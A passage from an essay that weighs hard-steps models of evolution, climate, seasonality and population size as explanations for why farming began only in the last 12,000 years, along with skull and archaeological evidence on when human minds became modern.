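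Whitmire also imagines someone who wonders whether their parents were using contraception. He takes the chance of conception in a year to be 85 per cent without it and 1 per cent with it, so if use and non-use were equally likely beforehand, the person should be 99 per cent sure that their parents weren't using it. That answer is right, but it is easy to reach without his principle, because couples of both kinds exist and most children come from those who weren't using contraception. A ceiling set by the laws of nature would be the same on every planet, so there is no mixed population of high-ceiling and low-ceiling civilizations to count, and the analogy doesn't settle the dispute about the ceiling.

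On both assumptions, and on Whitmire's view, the existence of a civilization either doesn't change the odds of a high ceiling or raises them. But if different species have different ceilings, selection can work the other way, so that most species able to build a civilization have ceilings not far above the threshold. A bird can't fly with a very heavy head, and an octopus usually lives only a few years, so the best brains they could evolve might be very different. If a team accepts only players over 2.10 metres tall, most of its players will be only a little over 2.10 metres. Similarly, suppose that each time the level of intelligence doubles, the number of species with ceilings above it falls to a tenth. Nine in ten of the species with ceilings above the threshold would then have ceilings less than twice as high as the threshold.

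This would produce the coincidence that Chalmers finds surprising, without any direct connection between what farming requires and what brains can do. It would limit only evolved brains.

It is unknown whether ceilings really thin out so steeply, but other animals give some hints. Shulman and Bostrom note that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and that octopuses, crows and elephants all developed complex learning and tool use separately from humans. Reaching that level can't have been very difficult, at least for animals that already had nervous systems. None of them reached the human level, but that may be because humans filled the niche first. Observation selection effects also can't have hidden failures in these lineages, because people would be here to notice them whether or not crows used tools.

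### The hard-steps debate

Carter used similar reasoning to argue that creatures like humans are very rare. In 1983 he noted that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and that the Sun will last about 10 billion years in all. He assumed that the time intelligence typically takes to evolve is unrelated to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared long ago. He concluded that it is much longer, so on most planets intelligence does not evolve in time, and on the few where it does, it usually evolves late. He attributed this to one or two "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the time available. His candidates were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development.

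The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the model with locks, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails. In Hanson's example of a success, the last three locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, so the hundred-hour lock took about as long as the one-hour lock. Successful people tend to have about as much time left at the end as they spent on each hard lock. A planet's remaining habitable time therefore gives a rough idea of how many hard steps its history contained.

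For the same reason, several hard steps are unlikely to occur close together. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one has occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines parted. On this model, an apelike brain became a human one mostly through ordinary evolution, with perhaps one very unlikely step. That is some reason to doubt that gains in intelligence had become nearly impossible by the end of this period, but it doesn't show how much further intelligence could increase.

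Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, dispute Carter's assumption that the two timescales are independent. Life changed the Earth's surface in ways that allowed new kinds of life, so complex animals may have been able to evolve only after conditions such as oxygen levels became suitable. Humans would then have appeared late because the conditions for them arose late, and no step in their evolution need have been improbable.

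Mills and colleagues' objection to Carter also applies to the coincidence calculation for the ceiling. Carter saw two surprisingly close quantities, assumed that they had separate causes, and looked for an explanation in selection. Mills and colleagues proposed a causal connection, which would make the match unsurprising. The 5 per cent figure for a low ceiling likewise depends on the assumption that nothing connects the ceiling to the threshold.

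Mills and colleagues also doubt that human intelligence was a unique event. All eight earlier lists of hard steps that they compare include *Homo sapiens*, but they find that other animals have most of its abilities to some degree, including tool use and problem-solving. Several human relatives may have developed humanlike intelligence before *Homo sapiens* "pulled up the ladder" by taking over their niche and driving them to extinction. Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

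Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends a version of the model with fewer steps. The original formula puts the last of n hard steps, on average, at n/(n + 1) of the way through a planet's habitable life. Humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through the Earth's, which gives four steps. Watson adds about 1.5 billion years during which the next step could not yet happen, because oxygen was still building up or the descendants of the first complex cells were still diversifying. With this delay, the best fit is two or three steps, including the appearance of humans. He still considers the human combination of traits unlikely because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

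Astronomers could eventually help decide between the two accounts. If there are no hard steps, planets that stay habitable long enough should commonly develop oxygen-rich atmospheres. Watson expects such atmospheres to be very rare, because he thinks oxygen-producing photosynthesis was itself a hard step. Finding oxygen together with methane on several distant planets would be strong evidence against his view, but it would not show how intelligent their inhabitants could become.

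Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, reduce the list to two obstacles, the genetic code and symbolic language. In each case, a code and something able to interpret it had to develop together, since neither is much use alone. They conjecture that evolving populations usually stray from the narrow path to such a pair and settle into a stable state without it. Even if they are right, a hard step need not be the last useful one. The genetic code came billions of years before the first brain, and all life since, from bacteria to people, has depended on it.

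## Why did farming and cities begin only in the last 12,000 years?

*Homo sapiens* lived for about 288,000 years before anyone farmed, which is some evidence against the idea that civilization began as soon as people were intelligent enough for it. For much of that time, people may have had the intelligence but lacked something else, such as a stable climate, a reason to store food, or enough neighbours to learn from.

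### When and where farming began

According to *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small societies combine farming with foraging, the oldest cereals with the physical marks of domestication are between 12,000 and 11,000 years old. One such mark in wheat is that the ripe ear holds its grain until it is threshed, instead of breaking apart and scattering it as wild wheat does. People cultivated wild cereals even earlier, in some cases before the end of the last ice age, according to recent finds.

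Farming also began independently in many other places, though researchers disagree about how many. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, counted about ten origins and doubted that the list would double. *Let's go fishing* gives at least eleven, and *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* gives a dozen. *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns of reliance on agriculture* gives the highest figure, up to 19 areas of Asia, Africa, Oceania and the Americas, all between 12,000 and 4,000 years ago.

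The counts differ partly because it is hard to tell whether people in a region invented farming or learned it from neighbours. For example, farmers in the highlands of northern Ethiopia and Eritrea grow a cereal called t'ef. *The genomics of t’ef and finger millet domestication and spread* describes the region as a likely origin of some African crops, but also lists theories in which farming came there from Egypt, Sudan or southern Arabia.

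The evidence that farming began independently is clearer in other cases. Richerson and colleagues point out that farmers in each well-studied centre began with local plants, that the early layers contain no crops from other centres, and that none seems to have had farming neighbours at the time. People in eastern North America were growing sunflowers, goosefoot and a local squash thousands of years before Mexican maize reached them.

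| Region | Early farming | Later development |
|---|---|---|
| Near East | Domesticated cereals 12,000 to 11,000 years ago | Farming villages such as Jarmo by 9,000 years ago |
| Mexico | Squash about 10,000 years ago | Maize and beans about 6,000 years ago |
| South Asia | Domesticated rice about 9,000 years ago | Full reliance on farming after 4,000 years ago |
| Eastern North America | Sunflower and other local plants 6,000 to 4,500 years ago | Maize a major crop about 1,100 years ago |

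The South Asian dates come from *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, and most of the others come from Richerson and colleagues.

Farming began separately in at least five regions outside the Americas: the Near East, northern China, southern China, Africa and probably New Guinea. Suppose that the timing of these origins was unconnected, that people had lived in all five regions for 300,000 years, and that farming was equally likely to begin at any time. Each origin would have a 4 per cent chance of falling in the last 12,000 years, and the chance that all five did would be about one in ten million. People reached some of these regions much later, but even if they had been in each for only 50,000 years, the chance would be about one in 1,250. Something probably changed on several continents at about the same time, and the end of the ice age is the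 obvious candidate.

### Was the ice age too unstable for farming?

Richerson and colleagues hypothesize that nobody could have developed farming during the last ice age, because the climate was too dry, too low in carbon dioxide and, above all, too changeable. Their main evidence is ice from Greenland, which preserves dust and a mix of oxygen isotopes that varies with temperature. The ice-age layers record large temperature swings that lasted for centuries or millennia and often began and ended abruptly, as well as spikes of warmth or cold a decade or two long. Sediments off the coast of California also show that water temperatures there fluctuated by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene.

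Farmers depend on a few kinds of plant, so a bad year hurts them more than it hurts foragers, who can eat something else. Even today, weather destroys roughly a tenth of a typical country's harvest. If the ice-age climate was more variable than today's by as much at farming latitudes as in Greenland, Richerson and colleagues think ice-age farmers would have suffered crippling losses in more years than not. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Stored grain will feed a village through the winter, but it is little help against several bad harvests in a row.

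Farming also takes a long time to develop. People have to learn which plants to combine for a balanced diet, how to process them, and how to divide the work. At Jarmo, in the foothills of the Zagros mountains, the change from light use of plants to settled farming took about 4,000 years, which was fast. During the ice age, the climate would have changed several times in 4,000 years, and the wild cereals would have moved with it. A band that had become expert at harvesting barley in one valley might have found a few generations later that barley no longer grew there.

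Low carbon dioxide made plants less productive. The air contained about 190 parts per million during the last ice age and about 250 at the start of the Holocene, and plants grow faster as the concentration rises over that range. At lower concentrations, leaves also need more pores and lose more water through them, so plants would have suffered more from the dry climate. Land stored an estimated 33 or 60 per cent less carbon at the coldest point of the ice age than in the Holocene, depending on which of two climate models is used.

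The last cold spell helps separate the effects of climate and carbon dioxide on the start of farming. From about 14,500 years ago the climate was almost as warm and stable as it is now, and the Natufians, a people of the eastern Mediterranean, settled in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley. The cold returned between about 12,900 and 11,600 years ago, a period called the Younger Dryas, and the Natufians went back to a wandering life. Their successors domesticated the same plants after the warmth came back. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the cold spell, so the Natufians' retreat suggests that an unstable climate was enough to discourage reliance on plants.

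Some archaeologists think instead that hardship during the Younger Dryas drove the Natufians to start planting. Richerson and colleagues reply that about 15 similar downturns earlier in the ice age did not lead to farming anywhere, and that most later origins of farming did not follow a downturn. This is a good argument against hardship as a general explanation, but hardship could still have driven the Natufians to plant.

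"Impossible" is probably too strong a word. At Ohalo II, a camp on the Sea of Galilee about 23,000 years old, people ate a lot of plant food, and evidence of cultivation in the ice age would count against a theory that rules farming out. Richerson and colleagues expect that ice-age people often relied more on plants for a while and then gave it up. In this weaker version of the theory, people could plant seeds, but the climate rarely let them continue long enough to become farmers.

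A stable climate also explains why farming spread once it had started. Farmers get more food from a piece of land than foragers do, so their numbers grow and they can gain their neighbours' land by purchase, persuasion or force. Richerson and colleagues call this a competitive ratchet and conclude that in the Holocene farming was bound to take over eventually wherever the land suited it.

### Seasons and storage

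The tropics were warm throughout the ice age, and the economist Matranga (2024) asks in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* why people there did not start farming tens of thousands of years earlier. Richerson and colleagues partly explain this by low carbon dioxide everywhere and highly variable tropical rainfall. Matranga thinks the difference between the seasons was what mattered.

In a small example of his model, a band can gather 1.5 units of food on a hill in July but only 0.5 in December, when a nearby valley offers 0.6. If the band moves between the two, it eats 1.5 units in July and 0.6 in December, or 2.1 in all. If it stays on the hill and stores its surplus, it eats 1 unit each month, or 2 in all. In the model, how well people live depends on the product of the two months' food, because a hungry month does more harm than a month of plenty does good. The settled band scores 1 × 1 = 1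 and the wandering band 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the settled band is better off even though it eats less.

If the seasons are milder, the hill might offer 1.3 units in July and the valley 0.8 in December. The wanderers then score 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 and should keep moving. Stronger seasons can therefore turn wanderers into settlers without any change in the people themselves. Matranga argues that farming became much easier to develop once people lived beside their stores all year.

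Changes in the Earth's orbit strengthened the seasons around the time farming began. At the height of the ice age, 22,000 years ago, the Earth's axis tilted less than it did later, and the planet was farthest from the Sun during the northern summer, so northern seasons were mild. By 12,000 years ago, sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere varied more between summer and winter than at any time in the previous 50,000 years.

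Matranga tested whether more seasonal climates led people to take up farming, using simulated climates for the last 22,000 years. In his preferred estimate, places where the gap between summer and winter temperatures was 8°C larger took up farming about 1,500 years earlier, though his introduction gives 1,000 years. He also estimated that a place's chance of inventing farming in any 500-year period was about 1 in 20,000 where summer was no warmer than winter, and 1 in 77 in the most seasonal places. These estimates rest on only the seven inventions that specialists generally accept as fully independent, so the exact figures are unreliable.

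Matranga predicted that the seasons grew stronger before farming began, and that people settled before they farmed, settled before they stored food intensively, and stored food before they farmed. He checked these four predictions against the archaeological sequence in each of the seven cases, which made 28 tests, and found support in 22. All four predictions held up in the Middle East, northern China and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The fit was worst in Mexico, where people grew some crops before they settled, and in eastern North America, where they stored some food while still nomadic.

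Skeletons also support the idea that early farmers gave up some food in exchange for security. When a starving child eats well again, the sudden growth leaves a mark in the long bones called a Harris line. Hunter-gatherers in the central Ohio Valley averaged 165 centimetres in height and had 11 Harris lines each, while the farmers who followed them were about 3 centimetres shorter but had only four lines. In five of seven such comparisons, the number of lines fell markedly after people took up farming. Hunter-gatherers who declined to farm may therefore have had good reason, because for well-fed people in a mild climate farming meant more work and less food.

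Matranga emphasises strong seasons and Richerson's group emphasises a stable climate, but their explanations are compatible. Storing food works well against shortages that come every winter but badly against unpredictable ones. The early Holocene had strong seasons and an otherwise stable climate, the conditions in which storage is most useful.

### Did people have to fill the world first?

An older theory, which the anthropologist Mark Cohen put forward in 1977, holds that people took up farming when their numbers had slowly grown until wild food ran short. Richerson and colleagues show that growth would have been far too fast for this to explain the delay. In the standard model of a population with limited resources,

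dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K),

where N is the number of people, K is the number that the land can support, and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. If z is the share of K that the population has reached and z₀ is the share at the start, the time it takes is

t = (1/r) × ln[z(1 − z₀) / (z₀(1 − z))].

A population that starts at 1 per cent of what the land can support and can grow by up to 1 per cent a year reaches 99 per cent in ln(99 × 99) ÷ 0.01, or about 920 years. A sceptical archaeologist objected that people would have to fill up all of Asia first. But at the same growth rate, ten thousand people with 100 million square kilometres to fill, at one person per square kilometre, would reach 99 per cent of capacity in about 1,400 years.

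People must therefore have run short of land and food repeatedly during the 288,000 years before farming. Over such long periods, population size depended on how quickly people found better ways to get food, not on how quickly they could have children. A slow build-up of hunger therefore can't explain the delay, but population size could still have mattered by affecting how quickly people improved their methods.

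### How many people does it take to keep a skill alive?

People learn from others how to make a fishing net or a bow, or how to remove the poison from a root, rather than inventing the method from nothing, and they occasionally improve it. Anthropologists call the accumulated result cumulative culture, and it is more than any one person could invent. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) uses a simple model to show that a small population can lose such skills even if its members are as intelligent as anyone else.

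In the model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. Learners also differ from one another by an amount that depends on β, so a few of them, through luck or experiment, turn out better than the person they copied. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. For the bell-like, lopsided distribution that Henrich uses, the best of N learners exceeds the typical one by β(ε + ln N) on average, where ε is about 0.577. From one generation to the next, average skill therefore changes by

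Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N).

Skill grows if this is positive and decays if it is negative, so a group keeps a skill only if its number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − ε). That is about 620 learners for a skill with α/β = 7 and about 4,500 for a harder one with α/β = 9. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the number by about 2.7, so a skill with α/β = 12 would need about 91,000. The table shows the change in skill per generation, in units of β.

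| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| 800 | +0.3 | −1.7 |
| 5,000 | +2.1 | +0.1 |

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. He estimates that about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, and that about 800 of them were potential learners of any one craft. Their toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had made bone tools for at least 15,000 years but stopped about 3,500 years ago, and Henrich thinks they also lost warm clothing and possibly fishing. But their stone tools improved a little, as the model predicts for an easier skill in a group of 800.

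Contact between groups can make up for small numbers. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, simulated 100 small groups that exchanged members. Once there were more than about 50 groups, adding more made little difference. The results depended on how densely the groups were packed and how far people moved between them.

Powell and colleagues used this to explain why art, ornaments, bone tools and fine stone blades became common in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, although many of them had appeared in southern Africa about 45,000 years earlier and then vanished. From genetic data, they estimated how densely people lived in Europe at the start of this change, and when other regions had reached the same density. Sub-Saharan Africa reached it about 101,000 years ago, not long before many of these things appear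 in the African record. The match was worse in southern Asia, where the method gives a date of 52,000 years ago but the first archaeological evidence is about 30,000 years old. The genetic data also don't show the fall in population that would explain why the African innovations disappeared, though Powell and colleagues suggest that their method could have missed one.

### The dispute over population size

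Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticize both models. They argue that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that skill would not depend on group size in this way if everybody did so, or if everybody copied whatever was most common. They add that a shrinking group could practise more instead of falling back on simpler tools.

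They also dispute the facts about Tasmania. In their view, bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. But Henrich's model predicts that a shrinking population will lose its most difficult skills first.

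Their broadest evidence comes from eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible influence on cultural complexity. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools. Four others found that complexity was linked only to how risky the environment was. Vaesen and colleagues add that, according to newer genetic estimates, Africa's population was shrinking when modern-looking artefacts first appeared there, and Europe's was at its lowest when they first appeared there.

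*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues later the same year, answers the objection about parents with an argument from Henrich's original paper. If learners copy the most skilled person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill becomes p[−α + β(ε + ln N)]. When p is a tenth, skill grows or decays ten times more slowly, but the number of learners needed to keep it stays the same. The objection holds only if almost nobody learns from skilled people outside the family, and Henrich and colleagues cite evidence that people do. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and respected shamans. The model is also supported by laboratory experiments in which larger groups of learners kept or improved difficult skills better than smaller groups.

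The two sides disagree most about the eight studies. Most of these used each society's total population, but the model is about the number of people who learn from one another. A village of 300 that trades and marries with twenty others has a much larger pool of teachers than an isolated village of 1,000. This is a fair objection to the negative results, but it also makes the theory hard to test, because nobody knows who learned from whom 100,000 years ago. Vaesen and colleagues were not persuaded, and called the Tasmanian effect a red herring in the title of their reply. The model does show that a lack of new tools need not mean a lack of intelligence, but it is still uncertain whether small populations held back ice-age technology.

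### Why was there no farming in the last interglacial?

When the warm last interglacial began, about 130,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* had already existed for about 170,000 years. If the ice age was all that prevented farming, people should have been able to start then, but archaeologists have found no sign that they did.

The climate of earlier interglacials may have been less suitable for farming than it looks. Richerson and colleagues note that in an Antarctic ice core, each of the four interglacials before the present one was a short, sharp peak of warmth, whereas the Holocene has been a plateau lasting 11,600 years. One Greenland ice core also suggests that the last interglacial was more variable than the Holocene, but a second core drilled nearby does not match it, probably because the flow of the ice disturbed the deep layers. Other evidence suggests that the last interglacial was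 suitable for farming. Carbon dioxide was higher than in the Holocene and stayed high for about 20,000 years, and some records show a stable period from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago. That is about as long as people took in the Holocene to develop farming or intensive plant gathering almost everywhere outside the coldest regions. The data available in 2001 do not by themselves rule out farming in the last interglacial.

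Richerson and colleagues therefore also argue that the people of the last interglacial were "uniformly archaic in behavior", and very likely neither cognitively nor culturally capable of developing farming. This concession limits their climate hypothesis to the later part of the delay. "Uniformly" now looks doubtful, because Powell and colleagues report signs of modern behaviour in Africa from 70,000 to 90,000 years ago, and possibly from as early as 160,000 years ago. Fossil and genetic evidence is needed to tell whether the minds of the interglacial people were different from ours. If the difference was only cultural, small populations could explain it.

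Matranga's theory that strong seasons led people to farm can't by itself explain why nobody farmed in the last interglacial, when northern seasons were even stronger than at the start of the Holocene. The Earth's orbit was more elongated then than it is now, and about 127,000 years ago the planet was closest to the Sun in the northern summer. His climate data go back only 22,000 years, so his tests can't address the problem. If his theory is right, people in the last interglacial must have lacked something else, such as good methods of storing food.

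Population size better explains why people didn't farm during the last interglacial, because sub-Saharan Africa reached the density that Powell and colleagues consider critical only about 101,000 years ago, after that warm period had ended. It doesn't explain why people didn't farm between about 45,000 and 12,000 years ago, when they had grinding stones, nets and long-distance trade. The basic tools for using plants existed at least 10,000 years before the Holocene.

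| Explanation | Last interglacial | Later ice age | Early Holocene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable climate | Possibly stable enough | Too unstable | Stable |
| Strong seasons | Strong | Mostly weak | Strong |
| Enough connected people | Probably too few | Enough in some regions | Enough |

Together, these explanations could account for the whole delay. During the last interglacial, the climate was warm, but too few people were in contact with one another to build up the skills that farming requires. By the time there were enough people, the last ice age had begun, so the Holocene was the first period in which people had both the skills and the climate. This account doesn't require an increase in intelligence, but its explanation of the last interglacial depends on its weakest part, the link between population and skill.

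Farming also had fewer chances to begin in the last interglacial than in the Holocene. *Homo sapiens* lived mainly in Africa, though some had reached what is now Israel by about the end of the period, and Neanderthals and other relatives occupied much of Europe and Asia. Most of the independent origins of farming in the Holocene were outside Africa. If origins occur at random, and Africa has an average of one in 10,000 years of stable climate, the chance of none in such a period is 37 per cent. If the average is two, the chance is 14 per cent. People in the last interglacial were fewer and had simpler tools, so the average would have been lower and the chance of no farming higher. The absence of farming in that period is some evidence that people could not yet farm, but it is weaker evidence than the worldwide spread of farming in the Holocene might suggest.

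### From farms to cities

People in the Near East began to build cities about 6,000 years after they began to farm. In Mexico the gap was longer. People grew squash there about 10,000 years ago, but Monte Albán, one of the region's earliest cities, dates from about 2,500 years ago.

Early farming supported few people beyond the farmers themselves. Domesticated rice was present in South Asia for about 5,000 years before people there depended fully on farming, which they did only after crops arrived from western Eurasia and China. In eastern North America, maize remained a minor crop for about 900 years after it came from Mexico, then suddenly displaced several older crops. Cahokia, the largest town north of Mexico, grew up near the Mississippi soon afterwards. A city needs surplus food and a way to move it, and farmers had to breed better crops, dig canals and build up herds before they could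 supply both.

City people also have to cooperate with strangers. *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, by Richerson and Boyd, divides the change from small groups of relatives to vast organised societies into two stages. First, over several hundred thousand years, people evolved the capacity for cumulative culture, and with it larger and more cooperative groups. Societies with complex institutions came second, and only in the Holocene. People had to invent tax collection, courts and written records, and work out how to make them function.

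Some people who seemed well placed to farm took even longer to start. By 11,000 years ago the Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages, ate a lot of plant food and made enormous quantities of pottery. Yet the first clear domesticated plants in Japan date from about 3,000 years ago, and intensive farming arrived with rice from the mainland about 500 years later. Native Californians, who lived largely on acorns, never took up farming before Europeans came. Climate, local plants and the comforts of an existing way of life can explain differences of several thousand years, so we don't need to suppose that these people were less intelligent than the first farmers of the Near East. But the delay before the first farming was nearly fifty times as long as the delay between the first farms and the first cities.

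## Did human minds change before civilization began?

Climate and small populations can explain the whole delay before farming only if people were already mentally capable of farming. Richerson and colleagues supposed that people in the last interglacial, about 130,000 years ago, thought differently from people today. If so, part of the delay was the time minds took to improve. Skulls, artefacts and DNA give some indirect evidence of how ancient people thought.

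### Brain size and brain shape

In 1961, miners at Jebel Irhoud, in Morocco, uncovered a nearly complete human skull. Researchers at first took it for an African Neanderthal about 40,000 years old. *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* (Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues, 2017) describes new excavations at the site. The layer that held the bones was between 300,000 and 350,000 years old and contained the remains of at least five people. Their faces fall within the range of living people, but their braincases are long and low, like those of older human species. Hublin and colleagues conclude that evolution in the last 300,000 years mainly affected the braincase.

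Brain size had already reached the modern range. The Jebel Irhoud braincases held about 1,400 millilitres, according to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018). To find out when brain shape changed, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, scanned skulls to make digital casts of the space inside (endocasts), then compared the positions of hundreds of matching points on them. Archaeology magazine's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018) lists the sample as 20 fossil *Homo sapiens*, 89 present-day people, eight Neanderthals and ten individuals from other early human species.

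The more recent a *Homo sapiens* skull was, the rounder its endocast tended to be, and only endocasts from skulls less than 35,000 years old were as round as those of people today. Neubauer and colleagues infer that the modern shape arrived between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The range is wide because the sample has four skulls from 115,000 to 120,000 years ago and none from roughly the next 80,000 years, so the change could have come early or late in that gap.

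Most of the rounding came from bulges in the parietal areas, which contribute to planning, memory and tool use, and in the cerebellum, which helps with language as well as balance. In living people the round shape develops within a few months around birth, when the brain is forming much of its wiring. That makes a change in thinking plausible. But Neubauer acknowledges in *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, his account of the study, that these functions "did not necessarily change" along with the shape.

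Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, think that changes in the face reshaped the skull while the brain stayed much the same. A child's brain is nearly full size at five or six, but the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. If ancient brains had a different shape, the difference should already be visible in a six-year-old. The team digitally restored the skulls of a child and an adult from Herto in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years old, and added children and adults from the Israeli sites of Skhul and Qafzeh, 100,000 to 120,000 years old.

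The ancient children's endocasts did not differ significantly from those of living children (P = 0.36, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time), but the ancient adults' endocasts did differ from those of living adults (P = 0.002). Ancient people also had much larger faces relative to their brains, and the ratio of face size to brain size accounts for 46 per cent of the variation in endocast shape across all the species in the study.

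Neubauer had answered an earlier version of this objection by arguing that the face can't have driven the change, because modern faces appeared long before braincases became round. But the Herto measurements suggest that the size of the face mattered, rather than its shape. Over the last 160,000 years, faces shrank considerably but changed only moderately in shape.

The case for an unchanged brain rests on three ancient children. That is too few to reveal a modest difference, and even these three lie at the edge of the range for living children. The oldest lived 160,000 years ago, so the three are not evidence about the people of Jebel Irhoud, who lived at least 140,000 years earlier. But a change in the brain's shape does not necessarily mean a change in how people thought. Maya parents bound their babies' heads to lengthen the skull, and the Maya still had cities, astronomy and writing.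 Binding, however, presses on the brain from outside, whereas evolution may have changed how the brain itself grew.

### Did complex behaviour arrive late?

The archaeologist Richard Klein is the best-known defender of a late change in the brain. In a passage quoted in Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, Klein argues that "irrefutable art and personal ornaments" appeared only 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, and infers that full language appeared then too. He attributes the change to new combinations of genes. *The mystery of language evolution* also takes the late view, and describes the traces of the earliest *Homo sapiens* in Africa as "remarkably archaic".

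In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that this supposed revolution was an illusion created by looking mostly at Europe. They said many of its elements had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at different places and times. Later finds have strengthened their case. Most of the dates below come from Stibbard-Hawkes's survey, and the projectile date comes from *Earliest Stone-Tipped Projectiles from the Ethiopian Rift*.

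| Find | Place | Age in years |
|---|---|---|
| Timbers cut to fit together | Zambia | 476,000 |
| Ochre, a mineral pigment | Kenya | 295,000 |
| Stone-tipped projectiles | Ethiopia | More than 279,000 |
| Stone heated for toolmaking | South Africa | Perhaps 164,000 |
| Shell beads | North Africa | At least 142,000 |
| Paintings of wild pigs | Indonesia | 45,500 |
| Ivory figurine of a woman | Germany | 35,000 |

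The timbers are older than any known *Homo sapiens*, so some other human species probably cut them. The people of Herto also behaved in ways that are hard to call archaic. They carefully stripped the flesh from the skulls of three dead people, apparently as a ritual, and used obsidian, a volcanic glass, from as far as 289 kilometres away.

In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the African record region by region and found neither a date when a complete set of modern behaviours appears nor a steady build-up across the continent. Innovations appear in different regions at different times and last for different periods, and some long stretches show no development. Scerri and Will think people had similar mental capacities throughout but expressed them more or less depending on how large and connected their populations were.

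This patchiness is hard to reconcile with Klein's view. The beads and engravings of southern Africa disappeared after a few thousand years, but a gene that improves the mind doesn't usually vanish that soon after spreading through a population. The patchiness fits better with the idea that minds improved slowly and that the more inventive groups sometimes died out.

Klein's other argument is that most African sites from before 50,000 years ago contain no symbolic objects. To test how much this absence shows, Stibbard-Hawkes examined which possessions of three living peoples would survive. He used near-complete inventories from the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo and the G//ana of Botswana, made when they still lived mainly by hunting and gathering. The inventories list 256 artefacts in 48 materials. All three peoples have rich languages, myths, rituals and music, but few of their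 artefacts would last, apart from those containing metal, plastic or other traded materials. The parts that would survive tend to come from tools for preparing food and working materials. The decorated bark cloth of the Mbuti and the unfired clay dolls of the Hadza would disappear. An archaeologist who judged these peoples by what survived, as some have judged early *Homo sapiens*, might conclude that they had no symbols.

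The absence of beads at one site is therefore weak evidence that its people lacked modern minds, but absences at many sites might add up. Suppose that people with modern minds leave a lasting symbolic object at one site in ten. Finding none at a single site would then happen nine times in ten, while finding none at fifty independent sites would happen only about once in 200 times. But the sites probably weren't independent. People who move camp often and own only what they can carry will leave few ornaments anywhere, so a shared way of life could explain the absence at all fifty. Klein's theory predicts that early symbols would be rare, but their rarity doesn't settle the matter in his favor.

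### The sapient paradox

If people had essentially modern brains when they spread out of Africa some 60,000 years ago, why did villages, temples, money and writing take another 50,000 years? The archaeologist Colin Renfrew called this puzzle the "sapient paradox". He thought the later changes were cultural, and that settled life made them possible by surrounding people with durable things. For example, nobody could have had the idea of a unit of weight before handling and comparing heavy objects.

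*From Pleistocene to Holocene* applies the social brain hypothesis to the same puzzle. According to this hypothesis, primates with larger brains live in larger groups, and the mental effort of social life limits how large a coherent group can be. If so, the first large permanent villages held more people than anyone could keep track of, which is one reason they needed new institutions.

The delay is not a paradox if capable brains can go a long time without producing visible results, as happened with reading. Nearly every child today can learn to read, but nobody read anything until a little over 5,000 years ago, and most people in the world were illiterate until the twentieth century. Literacy is too recent and was too rare for the brain to have evolved for it, so reading relies on older abilities that served other purposes. The abilities needed for farming could also have existed long before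 anyone farmed.

### What the family tree implies

People in Mexico, West Africa and probably New Guinea invented farming independently. The ancestors of the New Guineans reached their region about 50,000 years ago and had little contact afterwards with the ancestors of the other two groups. Unless the abilities needed for farming evolved separately in each place, the common ancestors of all three groups already had them more than 50,000 years ago.

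Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, use the same reasoning to date the capacity for language. The deepest split among living populations separates the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else. Populations on both sides have full language, and the world's roughly 7,000 languages have strikingly similar structures. If the capacity had evolved after the split, some populations should lack it or have something quite different, so it must be at least as old as the split.

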